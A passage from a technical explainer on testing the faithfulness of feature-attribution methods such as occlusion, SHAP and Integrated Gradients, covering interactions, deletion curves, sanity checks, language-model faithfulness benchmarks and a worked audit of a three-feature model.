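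They also prove that the choice of the perturbation I determines which attribution scores best. The gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley value for removing random groups of features with suitable weights. Testing occlusion by removing single features therefore only compares occlusion with itself.

### What removing one feature at a time misses

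Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is on and 0 if both are off. When both are on, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, even though the output depends entirely on these two features. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because each feature adds 1 to the output when it is added first and nothing when it is added second.

| Removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by (0, 0) | Fall predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
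|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a test that removes only one feature at a time, (0, 0) has zero error and does better than (0.5, 0.5). When the test also includes removing both features, (0.5, 0.5) does better, with an average squared error of 0.17 compared with 0.33 for (0, 0). The lowest possible error is 0.11, for scores of 1/3 each. No pair of scores predicts the effect of all three removals correctly, because the effect of one feature depends on the other. An accurate explanation describes the two features together: removing both lowers the output by 1, and removing only one does nothing.

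If a lender refuses anyone with high debt or recent arrears, an applicant with both will still be refused after paying off the debt, because of the arrears. Removing one feature at a time would make it seem that neither problem mattered.

With ten features, a tester can remove each of the 1,023 possible groups, including all 45 pairs. A photograph of 224×224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, too many to test exhaustively. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing random pixels is also uninformative, because the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so they remove square patches instead.

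Redundancy is common inside neural networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases where researchers disable one component and the behaviour continues because another pathway compensates. If the output doesn't change when a part is removed, that part was not necessary on its own, but the model may still have used it.

### Deletion curves, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

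A deletion curve tests the effect of removing features together without trying every group. The tester removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output before the first removal and after each one. A lower average output is better. At (1, 1, 1), the correct attribution gives outputs of 4, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1.25. With the attribution (0, 0, 4), the tester removes x3 first. If x1 comes next, the outputs are 4, 4, 1 and 0, which average 2.25.

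The deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. The label-only attribution (3, 1, 0.8) ranks the features correctly, so it has the same curve as (3, 1, 0), and the test misses the false score of 0.8 that infidelity detects. The test does detect the label-only explainer at (1, 5, 1). The correct contributions there are (3, 5, 0), so x2 should be removed first, giving outputs of 8, 3, 0 and 0. The label-only explainer still ranks x1 first, which gives 8, 5, 0 and 0. A deletion test should therefore include inputs that have the same label but different correct rankings.

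Sufficiency (the fall in the output when the tester keeps only the top features, so lower is better) and comprehensiveness (the fall when the tester removes them, so higher is better) can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation:

| Model, with x1 and x2 both on | Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if x1 or x2 is on | x1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| 1 only if both are on | x1 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

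In the first model, x1 is sufficient but not necessary for the output, while in the second it is necessary but not sufficient. Both verdicts are right because sufficiency and necessity are different properties.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a single model on which a different explanation scores best for each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model has four binary features. With all four on, the output is 20, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features, and infidelity uses single-feature removal.

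| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. When only its top two features are on, the output is just 1, because the first feature has most of its effect in combination with the other features.

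Any two of the criteria rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tester has to decide what the explanation is meant to show and choose a criterion to match. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among several factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Choosing factors this way is equivalent to maximising a correlation between how many of the named factors the tester replaces and how far the score falls. That is a reasonable reading of "principal reasons", but correcting the named factors might not reverse the refusal. An applicant who wants to know if it would be reversed needs a test that replaces exactly those factors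 and checks whether the decision changes.

### Questions that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot settle

One class of explainers cannot answer some questions about a model, however carefully someone tests the explainers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies explainers that satisfy completeness and are linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

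A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to equal f(1) − f(0), so all three models below get a score of 1.

| Output between x = 0 and x = 1 | Score at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase in x at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |

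The score correctly measures how the output at x = 1 compares with the output at x = 0. It gives no information about how the output behaves near x = 1, which someone who wants to improve a credit score needs to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any input and any number of features, some model has any given combination of score and local behaviour. This holds provided that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks are. A rule that correctly classifies every rising model at least 80% of the time must therefore misclassify some falling model as rising at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

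This is a worst-case statement, and real models might be easier. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

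All of these methods, however, recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes in any differentiable model. For a specific larger change, running the model on the changed input is usually better than using an attribution. For example, one model call with $5,000 added to an applicant's income shows whether the increase would reverse a refusal.

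Questions about a range of changes take more calls. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the tester wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a range δ (here a distance, not the deviation). Trying n random values never raises a false alarm, and Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting a real effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five calls give a detection rate above 90% for one feature. An effect confined to the edge of the range would take about 11 calls. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Direct queries are therefore most useful for questions about only a few features, and an attribution can help to choose which ones.

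### Controls for the output test

A tester can check an output test by giving it deliberately wrong attributions. A sound test should reject the first four attributions in this table and accept the last.

| Control | How to make it | Infidelity in the three-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only explainer | Return one fixed list of scores for each predicted class | 0.0016 |
| Shuffled scores | Give the correct scores to the wrong features | 0.005 to 0.045 |
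| Another model's attribution | Explain a model with different weights, here x1 + 3·x2, and test the scores on the original | 0.02 |
| Disconnected feature | Give a score to a feature that never reaches the model | 0.0016 for a score of 0.8 |
| Feature known to matter | Add 2·x3 to the model's output and test the new correct scores, (3, 1, 2) | 0 |

Shuffling is an easy test to run, but a weak one. The partly false attribution (3, 1, 0.8) also beats every shuffled version of itself, so passing shows only that an attribution is better than chance. With three features, even the evidence for that is weak, because a random order has a one in six chance of being the best. With four features, there are 24 orders and the chance falls to about 4%.

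The last two controls need no retraining. To test a disconnected feature, the tester adds a column to the data and wraps the model in a function that drops the column before calling the model. Any credit the column receives is certainly an error, even if the column correlates perfectly with the output. This removes the doubt about the planted-feature experiments, where the model might have responded to the new feature. With a language model, the wrapper can delete a marked sentence from the prompt before passing it to the model.

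To create a feature that is known to matter, the wrapper instead adds a fixed effect of that feature to the output. An explainer or test that misses this effect, whose size is known, is unlikely to find effects that nobody knows about in advance. But the added effects are simpler than most of what a neural network computes, so passing this check is a minimum requirement.

### Randomising the model's weights

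The best-known control of this kind tests the explainer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and measured how much the attribution maps changed. If an explainer's maps stay the same, it cannot be using what the model learned.

When the network's weights were randomized, the gradient changed, as it should, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed and produced maps much like those of an edge detector. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores had changed, and their rank correlation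 with the original scores fell to about zero almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit, although the digit was unrelated to its label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a picture that contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps could be correct. Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network had to identify the digit, and another had to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation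 highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

Bad explainers can also score well on this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. A faithful explainer should sometimes return similar maps before and after the upper layers are randomised, because if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it whatever the upper layers do. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still strongly related. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the change in the output, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of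 LRP did clearly better than the gradient, even though Guided Backpropagation does worse than the gradient under randomisation.

Weight randomisation can therefore identify an explainer that ignores the model altogether, but it ranks the others poorly. A more informative version changes the model without changing its output at the input being explained. For example, the models 3·x1 + x2 and x1 + 3·x2 both output 4 at (1, 1, 1). Occlusion returns (3, 1, 0) for the first and (1, 3, 0) for the second, while the label-only explainer returns (3, 1, 0.8) for both.

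Explainers can also favour certain positions or tokens when there is nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models performed at chance, so the explainers should not have favoured any position or token overall. But for all six explainers, the top-scoring token followed patterns that chance could not explain. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the first position, and Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas. The models may cause some of this bias, because even a model that performs at chance can respond more to one position than another. They cannot cause all of it, because different explainers produced different patterns on the same model.

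### How well output tests recover a known dependence

Evidence on real models is harder to obtain because someone must first know which explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) solved this by creating pairs of language models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" is a faithful explanation only for the first model.

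They then counted how often each of seven faithfulness metrics preferred the faithful explanation on fact-checking, analogy, counting and multi-step reasoning tasks. On Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), all seven often failed to beat random guessing, which would be right half the time. Metrics that gave graded scores did better than those that gave a yes or no.

Several of these metrics are output tests, such as cutting a written chain of reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes. However, they evaluate written explanations, so the result does not directly apply to feature attributions. The main experiments also made the edits by putting the false fact in the prompt, and the comparison is fair only if the model relied on that fact. The same design would work well for attributions. In the small example, infidelity and a deletion curve both identify the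 right attribution for 3·x1 + x2 and for x1 + 3·x2.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses passages that contradict what a model has memorised. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good attribution should highlight that passage. With two conflicting passages, the answer shows which one the model used.

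They tested four explainers on five language models and four datasets. MechLight, which builds its scores from the attention heads that matter most for using the context, performed best. Integrated Gradients and raw attention did poorly in most settings. All four explainers became less accurate as the context grew longer, and all were biased by position when there were two passages. Occlusion, which masks one token at a time, and Integrated Gradients favoured the passage nearer the question, while MechLight and raw attention favoured the earlier one. An output test that masks single tokens makes the same measurement as occlusion, so it would probably share its bias.

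The "x1 or x2" problem also occurs on a larger scale in language models, because the same fact may be in both the prompt and the model's memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the sentences that an explainer selects, has the model regenerate its text, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every explainer, because the model could often write plausible text from memory. If the new text still supports the statement, the explainer may have chosen the wrong sentences, or it may have chosen the right ones and the model did not need them. Sun and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using false passages, which the model cannot have memorised.

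Most comparisons have no known answer to check against. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests CAGE, which traces influence through the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. CAGE won all 40 sentence-deletion comparisons on two question-answering datasets, with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters, and another 40 out of 40 on mathematics problems. This is strong evidence that CAGE ranks sentences better by their effect when deleted. A set of conflicting passages could test whether it also recovers a dependence that someone built in, which these comparisons don't measure.

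*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes to the input, and if the model's training included changes of that kind. The second condition addresses the unrealistic inputs that deletion often creates, but only someone who trains the model can meet it.

Cost is a further obstacle with commercial models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculate that 50 LIME or KernelSHAP explanations of GPT-4o, at 1,000 samples each, cost more than $100. They explain a cheaper model instead, after checking statistically that its explanations also predict the expensive model's outputs. This kept over 90% of the fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. It makes sense to compute the explanation on the cheaper model but run the final output test on the expensive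 one, since the explanation is meant to describe the expensive model's behaviour.

### An audit of the three-feature model

The audit compares occlusion with the label-only explainer at (1, 1, 1), using a baseline of zeros and the score as the output. Beforehand, the tester limits δ to 10% of a feature's score and infidelity to 1% of the variance of the changes in output.

1. Zero-noise control. The tester runs each explainer again on the unchanged input. Both return the same scores as before, so there is no explainer noise to allow for.
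2. Magnitude sweep. At σ = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, occlusion's δ for x1 is 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24. It doubles with the noise, so there is no sign of a kink, and practically no draw changes the label. The label-only explainer's δ is 0 throughout.
3. Forward perturbation check. At σ = 0.05 and n = 58, occlusion's deviations are about 0.12, 0.04 and 0. The first two are 4% of the scores, so occlusion passes. The label-only explainer passes with deviations of 0.
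4. Output test. Occlusion's infidelity is 0. The label-only explainer's is 0.0016, or 6.4% of the variance, so it fails. The tester also removes each of the seven possible groups of features. Occlusion predicts every fall exactly, while the label-only scores are wrong by 0.8 for the four groups that include x3.
5. Controls. The output test rejects all five ways of shuffling the correct scores. After the tester adds 2·x3 to the model, it accepts (3, 1, 2) and rejects the old scores, whose infidelity is now 0.01.

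For occlusion, the first four steps take about 2,300 model calls, and only 207 of them are for the output test. If model calls are limited, the output test should come first.

With other models and explainers, the results can combine in several ways. "Controls" here means the checks on the output test in step 5.

| Zero-noise control | Forward check | Output test | Controls | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
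| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The scores match the model for the changes tested, and similar inputs get similar scores |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The scores are stable but wrong, as with the label-only explainer |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | The scores are right for this input, but the model's dependence changes nearby, so each input needs its own explanation |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | The scores are unreliable here, perhaps because of a kink or rapid fluctuations in the gradient |
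| Fail | Any | Any | Any | The explainer is too noisy to judge, so it needs more samples before the tester repeats the audit |
| Pass | Any | Any | Fail | The output test cannot tell right scores from wrong ones, so the tester should change the perturbations or the criterion |
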